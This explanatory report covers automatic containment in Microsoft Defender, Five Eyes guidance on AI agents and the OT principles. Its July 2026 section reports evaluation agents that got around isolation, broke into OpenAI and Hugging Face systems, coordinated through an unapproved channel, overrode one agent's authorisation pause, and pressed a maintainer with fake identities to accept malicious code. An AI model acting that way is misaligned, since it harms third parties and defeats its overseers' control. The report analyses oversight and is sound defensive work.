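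A SOC could have new analysts reach their own verdict on some alerts before they see the agent's. This would give them practice, provide the independent check that the university study lacked, and prepare them for days when the agent is unavailable. When the university's agent was offline for maintenance, three analysts asked when it would be back. A power company's SOC would have to keep sorting alerts during such an outage.

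## Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products, can cut a computer off from the network or disable an employee's account without anyone's prior approval. Microsoft calls this feature automatic attack disruption, and it has a human on the loop. Like a triage agent, it can miss an attack, but its mistakes can also stop someone's work within minutes. Microsoft has published several accounts of attacks that the feature stopped, but very little about how often it acts against harmless users.

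Microsoft says the feature has been disrupting attacks at real organisations since 2022. It uses several kinds of model, whereas the coding agents rely on a single large language model. Microsoft's overview lists graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, which the company trains on past incidents and data from its security products.

### From signals to a contained computer

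Defender first combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, because one signal is rarely enough to distinguish an attack from legitimate work. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* points out that a developer with three remote sessions open can look much like an intruder moving from machine to machine.

Defender then identifies the accounts and devices the attacker controls, and tests whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Microsoft says it keeps its confidence for containment at 99 per cent or higher. If the evidence is strong enough, Defender chooses among actions that vary widely in how much they interrupt work.

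| Action | What Defender does | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other computers running Defender refuse traffic to and from the suspect one | The device's connections to computers without Defender |
| Contain a critical server | Blocks particular kinds and directions of traffic | The server's essential functions |
| Isolate a device | Software on the device blocks nearly all of its traffic | The link to Defender, and any exceptions the customer has set |
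| Contain a user | Protected computers refuse the account's risky connections | The account itself, which stays enabled |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account in the company's directory | Nothing that requires the account |

Microsoft announced automatic isolation as a preview in May 2026. The older "contain device" action is enforced by neighbouring computers, so it can block a machine that has no Defender software, but it does little for a laptop in a café. Isolation works there because the laptop itself enforces it. If the laptop is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days.

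The preview covers only employees' workstations that Defender manages. Defender restricts servers more narrowly. On a domain controller, which checks the logins for a whole network, it blocks only the traffic an attacker would use, since disconnecting the controller could lock everyone out. Microsoft also argues that critical systems produce less unusual but harmless activity than ordinary ones, so a detection there is more likely to be a real attack. According to Appel, who writes about Microsoft's security products, containing a user similarly blocks remote logins and file sharing but lets legitimate traffic through.

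iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that isolation ends automatically after a set period and that operators can end it sooner. The time limit caps the disruption from a mistaken isolation, but an infected laptop could return to the network if nobody investigates in time.

To release a device or account, an operator opens the incident, which is tagged "Attack Disruption", and selects the contained item. Microsoft advises finishing the investigation first, because an early release could let the attacker resume. It also warns that if a company runs a program that regularly checks that every current employee has an enabled account, the program could re-enable an account that Defender has just disabled.

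Remote release does not always work. If a laptop sends all its traffic through a company VPN (an encrypted connection to the office), isolation can also cut its link to Defender, and an operator may be unable to reach the laptop. Someone may have to repair it by hand, which takes longer if the employee works in another city.

### Exclusions and approval levels

Administrators can exempt particular accounts, internet addresses and groups of devices from automatic containment. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* generally advises against this because it leaves the exempt machines unprotected. A customer who wants to turn the whole feature off has to open a support case and explain why. The customer will still receive alerts, but Defender won't act on them.

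Each device group has one of five automation levels. "Full" lets Defender remove threats without approval. Three "semi" levels require approval for some or all repairs, depending on the folder that contains the suspect file. "No automated response" turns off automatic investigation and repair.

Attack disruption can act on devices in a semi group without manual approval, according to Microsoft's configuration page, despite the approval requirement at the semi levels. An administrator who selects "require approval for all folders" may therefore have to approve the removal of a malicious file, while Defender disconnects the whole computer without asking. Only "no automated response" exempts a group. None of the five levels has Defender propose a containment and wait for approval, which many cautious operators would probably want for a few important machines.

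Customers can also exempt programs and network destinations, such as a backup service, from isolation. The same exemptions apply whether a person or Defender isolates the device. A broad list of exemptions written when analysts isolated machines by hand is worth reviewing, because each one also leaves a path open during automatic isolation.

trackr.live recommends that the people who run the business, and not only the SOC, decide which machines to exempt. Its examples include a tablet in an operating theatre and a workstation on a trading floor. A SOC analyst can judge how likely an attack is, but may not know what stops when the tablet goes dark. Someone also has to be ready to respond by hand when an exempt machine shows signs of attack.

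### What the 99 per cent measures

The 99 per cent figure is precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they record the actions they would have taken without taking them. It releases the detectors that meet its standard to a few customers at a time. Microsoft says the figure comes from production data and that experts review the automatic actions around the clock.

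Precision does not measure missed attacks. A detector that flagged only the most blatant intrusions could reach 99 per cent precision while missing most others. The figure also depends on how Microsoft classified which attacks were real, and it may not hold for every customer. A software company whose developers often run unusual commands could have far more false alarms than an insurance office.

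Defender for Endpoint, the part of the suite that protects computers, disrupts about 35,000 incidents a month, according to Cyber Security News. If 1 per cent of those were false, Defender would act against harmless activity about 350 times a month across all its customers, and a single incident can affect several accounts and devices. This estimate is rough, because detections and incidents may not match one to one, and 99 per cent is Microsoft's minimum rather than its average.

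Microsoft has not published a rate of false containment, as trackr.live noted in May 2026. The closest figures are for how many disabled accounts customers re-enabled. *Level up your defense* (eyalh, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, reports that customers re-enabled most disabled accounts after reviewing the incident, but that in one example 44 per cent remained disabled two weeks later. These figures don't separate mistakes from real attacks, because an employee whose password was stolen needs the account back once it is safe, and an account that stays disabled may have belonged to someone who had left.

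### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft's main published example of automatic isolation, which includes a timeline, comes from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch a second program from the attacker's server.

| Time | Event | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | The employee opens the file, and the Windows tool contacts the attacker's server | – |
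| 09:23:20 | The second program runs, and two Defender detectors respond | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the computer | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | Isolation begins | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete | 128 |

Microsoft observed no further malicious activity and no attempt to reach other machines. QNET's analyst took over an incident that Defender had already contained, and had a record of every step. The chief information officer of QNET's parent group said the team could now focus on the cause of an incident instead of racing to contain it.

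Defender took 102 of the 128 seconds to reach its decision. If an analyst had been watching and had approved the isolation within a minute, the attacker would have had about three minutes instead of two. The time saved by automation depends on how long QNET's analysts would have taken to notice the request, which Microsoft doesn't report. At night, a small team could easily take half an hour.

The 128 seconds also start at the first detection, not when the employee opened the file. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening between 08:30 and 09:22, which would have given the attacker one to 53 minutes before that detection. A summary further down the same page puts the opening at about 09:23, so it is unclear how long the attacker had.

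In Microsoft's example, Defender isolated a real company's computer without human help, quickly enough that the attack went no further. But Microsoft chose the example and is unlikely to have picked one in which Defender disconnected an employee over a harmless script, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. It also doesn't show that the attack would have succeeded if Defender had waited.

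Defender's results were more mixed in Microsoft's other cases. In one, the attacker's first malicious action exposed the credentials for the entire directory of accounts, and Microsoft acknowledges that it was then too late to prevent a complete takeover. Defender later blocked an administrator's account the attacker was using, but the attacker kept trying to reset passwords. Microsoft reports that in a 2023 case, Defender contained a stolen account in time to protect computers from encryption, and that the attackers came back the same day with other accounts, which Defender also contained.

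The closest thing to a comparison is an attack on a company that used two vendors' products. The attackers encrypted the domain controllers that ran the other product, but those that ran Defender survived. Microsoft selected this case too, and the two groups of servers may have differed in other ways. Results for every disruption over several months, including the false ones, would be much better evidence. Microsoft probably has most of these data, since it would need them to calculate its precision.

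### When to act before asking

A security team can decide whether Defender should act without approval by comparing the harm from the two mistakes Defender could make. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, D the extra harm a real attack does while Defender waits for approval, and F the harm of containing something harmless.

If the system acts at once, it does harm only when the attack is not real, so the expected harm is (1 − p)F. If it waits, the extra harm arises only when the attack is real, and the expected harm is pD. Acting at once is better when

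pD > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + D) > F, and therefore

p > F / (F + D)

The figures below are illustrative, in dollars.

| | Office laptop | Order-processing server |
|---|---|---|
| F, harm of a mistaken containment | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| D, extra harm from waiting | 180,000 | 500,000 |
| Threshold for acting at once | 10% | 80% |
| Expected harm of acting if p is 50% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
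| Expected harm of waiting if p is 50% | 90,000 | 250,000 |

If there is an even chance that the attack is real, the company should isolate the laptop immediately but ask before acting on the server. Waiting does more harm on the server than on the laptop, but acting on the server by mistake would do far more harm than waiting.

The right threshold depends only on the ratio of F to D. A threshold of 99 per cent is right when a mistake would do 99 times as much harm as waiting, which is very cautious for an ordinary laptop. At a probability of 60 per cent, the rule would favour isolating the laptop in the table, but a system with a 99 per cent threshold would leave it connected. Microsoft's threshold may make sense for a product that has to suit thousands of companies, because Microsoft doesn't know how much harm a mistake or a delay would do to each one. Analysts still have to deal quickly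 with the many incidents that are likely but not certain to be real.

D depends on how quickly people respond. If an analyst always responded within a minute, D for the laptop might fall to 5,000, which would raise the threshold from 10 to 80 per cent. It could therefore make sense to isolate the laptop automatically at three in the morning, when responses are slower, but to request approval at noon.

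The company could also reduce F, the harm from a mistake. If blocking only the suspicious traffic to its server cut F from 2 million to 125,000, the threshold would drop from 80 to 20 per cent, provided the narrower block still stopped the attack. Reducing the damage from a wrong action may be easier than making the detector more accurate, and this is the best argument for Defender's limited containment of domain controllers.

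The rule depends on the approver making the right decision. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts often accepted an agent's false verdicts, so asking for approval may take time without preventing many mistakes. The rule also depends on containment stopping the attack, but the attackers who returned with other accounts show that it may only slow an attack down.

It treats each action separately as well. A faulty detector could contain many computers on the same morning, and losing a server together with its backup does more damage than losing them on different days. And it adds every harm into one sum of money, which is a poor way to compare a delayed invoice with a delayed operation. A hospital might reasonably refuse a small chance of injuring a patient even where the average cost favoured acting. (Industrial systems, where a lost connection can affect physical equipment, raise further problems.)

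The hardest number to obtain is p. A company cannot use Microsoft's 99 per cent, because that figure is an average over many customers and over detections of varying certainty. It can record which of its own containments turned out to be justified, but a small company may need years to collect enough cases to estimate p.

### The argument from speed

The case for acting without approval is that attacks now move faster than people can respond. An early Microsoft post, D365Hub's *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, drew on dozens of ransomware cases and concluded that an analyst has less than 20 minutes to act once the attacker starts deploying the ransomware. An analyst who is asleep or working through other alerts will probably respond too late.

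Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports that attackers with AI tools can find credentials, spread through a network and steal data in minutes instead of days. The finding comes from the 2026 *Digital Defense Report*, in which Microsoft (2026) argues that AI can also let defenders work "at machine speed".

A summary of that report by Microsoft (2026) describes a test in which two models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each completed, without human help, a 32-step attack on a simulated company that had no defenders. In July 2026 researchers documented the first automated ransomware extortion attack outside a laboratory. The summary adds that AI still runs few attacks and that people still direct most complex intrusions. The argument from speed is therefore partly a forecast, though a reasonable one given how fast the models are improving.

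Some attacks take longer than a few minutes. The summary describes one ransomware group that took as little as 24 hours to go from breaking in to deploying its ransomware, which leaves time for a person to act if a detector notices the break-in. Whether there is time for human approval depends on the gap between the first reliable warning and serious harm. At QNET, the attacker's code was already running when the first warning came.

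Isolation also preserves evidence that slower manual responses can destroy. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), notes that staff used to respond to an infection by unplugging the computer, which erases the evidence in its memory. An isolated computer stays on, and investigators can still examine it through Defender.

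Most of these figures come from Microsoft, which sells Defender. But Coker reports that Microsoft's own attack testers found that most of the account-control weaknesses they exploit have nothing to do with AI, and that the main failure is too much standing access. This points to a remedy that doesn't require automatic containment, which is to give each account only the access it needs (least privilege). An attacker who steals an account with few rights can do less damage in 20 minutes, so least privilege lowers D and gives people more time to decide.

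### Containment that staff mistake for an attack

The simplest argument against automatic containment is that it will sometimes stop legitimate work. A company may discover an important dependency only when Defender breaks it. Microsoft (2025) expressed a similar worry in its *Digital Defense Report*, urging the industry to adopt AI cautiously because faster actions by attackers or defenders can have larger knock-on effects.

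Even a correct containment can cause confusion. CSO Online describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The company's analysts did not realise that Defender had done this, so they took the growing number of restrictions as a sign that an attack was spreading. They called in the security leadership before further investigation revealed the cause. Defender labels such incidents, but an analyst who starts from a complaint about a failed login may not see the label.

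The account of that incident comes from a student paper published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The paper also found that an attacker can use this kind of automation against its owner.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. The company advises customers to keep attack disruption on, adjust the automation level for each group of devices, and exclude particular users, devices or addresses where operations require it. It warns that customers who opt out entirely face a materially higher risk, because even a few extra minutes can help an attacker.

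Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, agrees that the tools are valuable, above all for organisations with too few security staff, but says that they need careful tuning and testing. Those organisations also have the least time to configure automatic containment. They could start with a small test. A team of two can isolate an ordinary laptop by hand one afternoon, see whether the help desk recognises what has happened, and time how long it takes to get the laptop working again. They can also use the recovery time to begin estimating F.

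## Government guidance on AI agents from May 2026

On 1 May 2026, six government cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five countries, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

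The agencies' bluntest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to apply to security work, where an agent may read private emails or disable accounts. Their advice is more useful for deciding which of an agent's actions should require a person's approval. That question became more pressing in July 2026, when agents in two sets of tests went beyond their assigned scope and acted against real organisations.

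### What counts as an agent, and what can go wrong

The agencies define agentic AI as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret a situation, make decisions and act. They concentrate on agents that combine a large language model with tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning. Unlike a chatbot, such an agent can pursue a loosely specified objective over many steps without continuous human intervention. Its designers give it a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, and set the triggers that start it.

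Coding agents and security agents both fit this definition, so the advice applies to both. Microsoft Defender's automatic containment is a borderline case because it combines several kinds of model, but wrongly isolating a server does the same harm whichever kind of model triggers it.

The agencies sort the risks into five kinds and illustrate them with invented examples.

| Kind of risk | What causes it | Example |
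|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, and can then change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so it keeps trusting a component after an attacker takes it over |
| Behaviour | The agent does something nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
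| Structural | Agents and tools depend on one another | One agent invents a result and the others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment wrongly, and scattered logs hide which one erred |

Most real failures would probably involve more than one of these. The purchasing agent example starts as a privilege problem, but the attacker's payments are recorded under the agent's trusted identity, so investigators also have trouble working out who was responsible.

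### The patch and the firewall logs

The agencies use the example of a patching agent to show how their controls work together. An organisation gives its software-patching agent write access to almost any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to patch every device and, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both.

Firewall logs record the traffic that a firewall allowed or blocked, and investigators may need them to trace an intrusion. The insider was not in the IT group that had the right to delete them, but the agent acted with its own, broader permissions. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights uses a trusted program to do what they could not do themselves.

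At least four of the recommended controls could have stopped the deletion.

| Control | What happens to the patch | What happens to the logs | How the control could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the requester belongs to an authorised group | It waits until the IT group asks | They stay | The insider may belong to the IT group |
| Have a second agent check each task against policy | It goes ahead | They stay if the second agent understands "clean up" as deletion | The second agent may misread the request too |
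| Give the agent no write access to logs | It goes ahead | They stay, whatever the agent decides | Installing patches may require administrator rights that also cover the logs |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person approves them | It goes ahead | They stay until someone decides | The reviewer may approve without checking |

Removing write access is the most dependable of the four because it works even if every model misreads the request, as the coding agent did when it took "clean up old branches" to include the shared server. If patching requires administrator rights, the organisation can send copies of the logs to a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

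The rule that holds deletions for approval covers an insider who does belong to the IT group. People should seldom need to delete logs by hand, so the rule interrupts them very little, and reviewers are less likely to approve by habit than they are with a coding agent's constant prompts. But software outside the agent has to enforce the rule, because if the agent had to recognise that "clean up" meant deletion, the rule would depend on the judgement that had just failed. The insider should also not be able to approve their own request.

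Several of the agencies' other controls limit what a compromised agent could do. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and systems should refuse any agent missing from a central register. High-impact actions should require temporary credentials, and the system should check an agent's rights before each privileged action. PocketOS had none of these protections when a coding agent deleted its production database. A Claude Code routine that acts under its user's name also does not meet the advice on separate identities.

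The agencies want organisations to log an agent's tool use, decisions and privilege changes, and to compare the agent's own reports with independent records. They concede that the logs can become huge and repetitive, which makes meaningful events hard to find. In this case, a good record of the agent's actions would show that it deleted the logs and who asked it to, but not what the deleted logs contained.

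The agencies recommend a way to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. This has a similar limit, because it would not bring back the firewall logs, which could be recovered only from a separate copy.

A faulty patch installed on every device at once could stop the whole company from working, which may be worse than losing the logs. The example nonetheless treats the patch as the harmless part of the request. The agencies say high-impact actions need prior approval, so a person should probably approve the company-wide installation too.

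### Deciding which actions need approval

The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. One reason is that if an agent mistakes a deletion for routine tidying, it will probably also judge that the deletion needs no approval. An attacker who can persuade an agent to delete a file may also be able to persuade it that it doesn't need to ask anyone.

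The agencies also want agents to stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain, which seems to give the agent some say over when approval is needed. The two recommendations are compatible if an agent can request extra approval but never skip required approval.

It is less clear whether the guidance allows a second model to decide, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Auto mode could fit the moderate tier if people have set the boundaries between tiers. But its classifier also judges whether the user has consented to an action, and Anthropic found that this judgment was its most common source of error.

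To set the boundaries, the agencies tell organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They give no scale and do not say whether "likelihood" means the chance of a mistake, an attack or both. The ratings below are an illustration for the patching agent, where likelihood means the chance that the action is wrong.

| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood | Reversibility | Reasonable rule |
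|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the software on each device | Low | Low | Nothing to reverse | No approval |
| Patch ten test laptops | Low | Medium | Easy | No approval, but someone watches |
| Patch every device | High | Low after the test | Slow | Approval |
| Delete firewall logs | High | Low | Impossible without a copy | Approval every time |

It seems safer to require approval whenever an action rates badly for reversibility and its impact is more than minor. An organisation should not simply average the three ratings, because deleting logs would then score as a medium risk on the grounds that mistakes are unlikely, even though nobody could correct one.

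The agencies name three kinds of action that should have a human checkpoint because errors can do serious harm: system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress", which means sending traffic out of the network. The last category is too broad for many security agents. A triage agent sends traffic out each time it looks up a suspicious address on an outside website, and approving every lookup would take much of the time the agent was meant to save. An operator could approve a short list of destinations in advance and have the agent request approval only for others.

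### Increasing autonomy in stages

The agencies advise organisations to give an agent limited access at first, expand it gradually, and evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to increase or reduce its autonomy. The patching agent might start by proposing a schedule, then patch a few test laptops under supervision, and later handle routine patches for all office laptops, without ever needing permission to delete logs.

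The guidance does not specify how much evidence should justify each step, and a short trial provides less than it seems to. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 3 per cent of its tasks still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Completing 100 tasks without a serious mistake therefore does not confidently rule out an error rate of nearly 3 per cent, or about 30 serious mistakes in the next 1,000 tasks. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake.

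Even that calculation holds only if later tasks resemble the earlier ones and the agent behaves the same way during evaluation as it does in use. The agencies doubt the second condition, warning that agents may change their behaviour during tests and that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Reversibility is a better reason to expand autonomy than a good test record, because it limits the damage if the record is misleading.

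### Low-risk tasks and high-privilege security work

The guidance is inconsistent about how far this expansion should go. In the introduction, the agencies tell organisations to use agents "only" for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but in the conclusion they tell them to start with such tasks. They also describe controls for high-stakes actions in detail, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. In its release notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations both to deploy agents incrementally and to limit them to low-risk tasks.

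Taken literally, the limit would rule out most of the security agents in use. Codex Security reads all of a company's code, and a triage agent reads the company's logs and emails, which are all sensitive even if the agent can't change anything. An agent that stops attacks from spreading needs to be able to disconnect machines or suspend accounts, and an attacker who took control of it could do the same.

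Yet the same agencies encourage defenders to use AI. In a blog post republished by New Business, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeated the low-risk limit but noted that agents can help with cyber defence. The NCSC also wrote a post with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, on using AI to harden systems and detect threats. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces that post.

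The Australian Signals Directorate goes furthest. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests that AI could automate triage and carry out several response playbooks at once, "at machine speed", while people oversee high-impact decisions. One of its examples is an AI model with "relatively broad permissions" that searches an organisation's architecture, user accounts and known flaws for possible routes of attack. This task would be highly sensitive even if the model couldn't act on its findings, because they would show how to break in.

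Under the directorate's rule, autonomous actions should be narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. This is more practical than the low-risk limit. Isolating an office laptop for a few hours could meet all three conditions, while erasing a mailbox would not be reversible. In uncertain cases, the directorate suggests that AI propose a containment action for a person to review.

This rule's wording is also unclear. In the same list, the directorate calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", and isolating a laptop changes its state. The two lines are consistent only if approving a type of action in advance counts as approval. The directorate probably means that it does, since it also recommends automated playbooks, but a cautious operator could conclude that each action needs its own approval.

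On this reading, the advice about risk is workable, because a security agent can have a dangerous job and still take only low-risk actions by itself. The advice about sensitivity is not workable, because an agent that read no sensitive data would be of little use for detecting intrusions, although defenders can limit what it reads and where its output goes.

Rules that restrict agents to reduce risk could instead increase it if attackers automate and defenders do not. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), which cites the guidance, argues that agents are far from all-powerful but already strong enough to change the economics of attack. The agencies do not weigh the harm an agent might do against the harm of an attack that staff are too slow to stop, so operators must make that comparison themselves.

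### Responses from lawyers, analysts and vendors

The strongest reservation comes from the law firm Mayer Brown, whose *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts more than 100 recommendations and suggests that organisations consider them alongside business priorities, the pace of innovation and their tolerance for risk. The firm notes that the guidance has no legal force but may shape regulators' expectations and industry standards. A company that ignored it might therefore have to justify that decision after an incident.

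The agencies make many recommendations but do not rank them, which makes the list difficult to use. A large bank can assign a team to it, but a small water utility might manage only five or six of the recommendations. The utility would do well to begin with separate identities, narrow permissions, logs the agent cannot alter, and approval for irreversible actions.

In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, the research firm Forrester welcomes the agencies' caution as a contrast with Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. Forrester thinks the agencies wrote with governments and critical infrastructure in mind, but expects other organisations to follow their advice. It also argues that the agencies have identified the problem and that AEGIS, its own framework, solves it, so its praise is partly meant to sell that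 framework.

The trade press took the guidance as a warning. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised it as advice to use agents only where strictly necessary, and cited the loss of PocketOS's database as a timely example. It also highlighted the suggestion that an organisation may be better off dropping a low-value repetitive process than giving it to an agent.

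Practitioners have mostly argued about timing. Cunningham (2026), in *AI agents securing the path from intent to action*, observes that organisations are already running agents in production while standards and controls remain unsettled. Cunningham works for Darktrace, which sells security software, but the point is fair. Advice to adopt agents slowly is little help to a company whose developers installed them last year. Such a company may need to start by finding out which agents it has and removing any access those agents do not use.

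### Agents outside their assigned scope in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 tested these ideas with agents far more capable than the one in the patching example. Both occurred during evaluations of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards deliberately turned off.

OpenAI ran the first evaluation internally, without the full safeguards that apply to its public products. The agents had to exploit specific test software to obtain a hidden answer, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

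The agents were looking for answers to their assigned tasks, many of which may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through an unapproved channel. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches the longer they worked.

In one exchange, an agent recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. This shows a danger in letting agents approve one another's actions, because they may share a goal that the operator does not. The exchange was, however, nothing like the controlled approval by several agents that the May guidance suggests.

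OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

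AISI ran the second evaluation, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model was among those tested, AISI authorised attacks only on that network. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It did not tell the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

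AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, apparently in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

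AISI stresses that this was not an escape, because AISI had provided the internet access. In some runs, set-up errors also led agents to treat the task as impossible within its scope. But some agents went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed. General security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

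AISI lists the missing instructions as one of several contributing factors, along with the lack of monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. It is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, as well as finer controls on internet access, and says that good containment should not depend on a model respecting its boundaries. Operators should likewise not rely on a written instruction where they can use a network block.

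Neither incident shows how often a security agent would exceed its scope in ordinary use, because the tasks were attacks, some of them extremely hard, and the safeguards were weaker than those customers would have. A company that uses an agent to attack its own network and find weaknesses is much closer to these conditions than one that uses an agent to sort alerts.

### What the agencies advised afterwards

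The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the OpenAI incident on 24 July. It noted that the missing safeguards did not reflect normal conditions, and continued to describe agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It told organisations to begin with lower-risk uses, dropping the word "only" from its earlier advice on low-risk tasks. It also told them to widen an agent's autonomy only as their confidence grew, and to keep a way of interrupting it.

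In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended this advice to individuals, telling them to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It was responding to a case in which an Australian's AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, but the agent caused harm through an action it chose along the way. This is a good reason to grade the risk of actions as well as tasks.

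Britain's NCSC put more emphasis on watching agents as they work. According to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called on 4 August for safeguards from the outset and real-time oversight, and said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. His warning fits both incidents, in which monitoring caught the agents days after they started.

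The NCSC followed this on 20 August with interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, since an agent or attacker may get past them. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account of the practical steps.

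Organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and write down the "red lines" it must not cross. They should always run it in a sandbox and, where possible, block network connections by default and allow only those it requires. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants real-time monitoring and named people responsible for the agent. Where feasible, logs should be tamper-proof, which would have protected the firewall logs in the May example.

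The NCSC also suggests running early trials in office hours, when more people can intervene, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. For automatic containment, this delays the main benefit, a quick response outside working hours. The order is still sensible, because a team that has watched the agent isolate laptops correctly during working hours for several months has some basis for trusting it overnight.

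The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its access to the network and the underlying model as well as stopping the program. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* quotes Scott Walker, chief architect at the security company Orange Cyberdefense, who also wants people to stay in control.

Stopping a security agent also removes a defence, perhaps in the middle of an attack. The Australian directorate advises defenders to test how their work would continue if an AI tool failed or they could no longer trust it. A team that has practised this can stop a misbehaving agent without first having to work out who will monitor the network.

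## Government principles for AI in industrial control systems

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary advice on using AI in the operational technology (OT) that runs physical equipment. CISA, in the United States, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate. Two other American agencies and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand also took part.

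The agencies are fairly relaxed about AI that reads a plant's data and gives advice, and much more cautious about AI that controls equipment. They mention autonomous defence against cyberattacks only briefly, as something software does in a company's business networks. An operator deciding what a security agent may do inside a plant will find more help in the agencies' general rules on access and approval, and in a guide to OT security that CISA and several US departments published in April 2026.

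### How a plant differs from an office

An industrial controller that fails or receives a false command can add too much of a chemical to a water supply or change traffic lights at the wrong moment, while an office computer failure usually means lost time or data. The agencies therefore reserve the word "safety" for physical safety and use "security" for the protection of information and computers. Safety and security can conflict. If an operator sends an unusual command to close a valve in an emergency, and a security agent blocks it because it looks like an attack, the block would endanger people near the valve.

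CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026) argues that it is "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply the office version of zero trust wholesale to a plant's operational technology (OT). Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user or device gets access merely for being inside the network, and defenders assume that an attacker has already broken in.

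Many plants run continuously, so operators have to save most patches for scheduled outages. Equipment can stay in service for decades and may no longer receive security support. A routine network scan that would barely affect an office network can knock an old controller offline. Most OT networks also lack authentication and encryption, and their logs are often sparse, so an investigator may not be able to tell who sent a command.

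A controller may have to respond to a sensor within a fraction of a second, and the December paper warns that AI systems may be too slow. This matters most when the AI takes part in control. Even encryption can add too much delay. The April paper generally prefers digital signatures, which show who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, partly because the plant can then keep running if a certificate expires.

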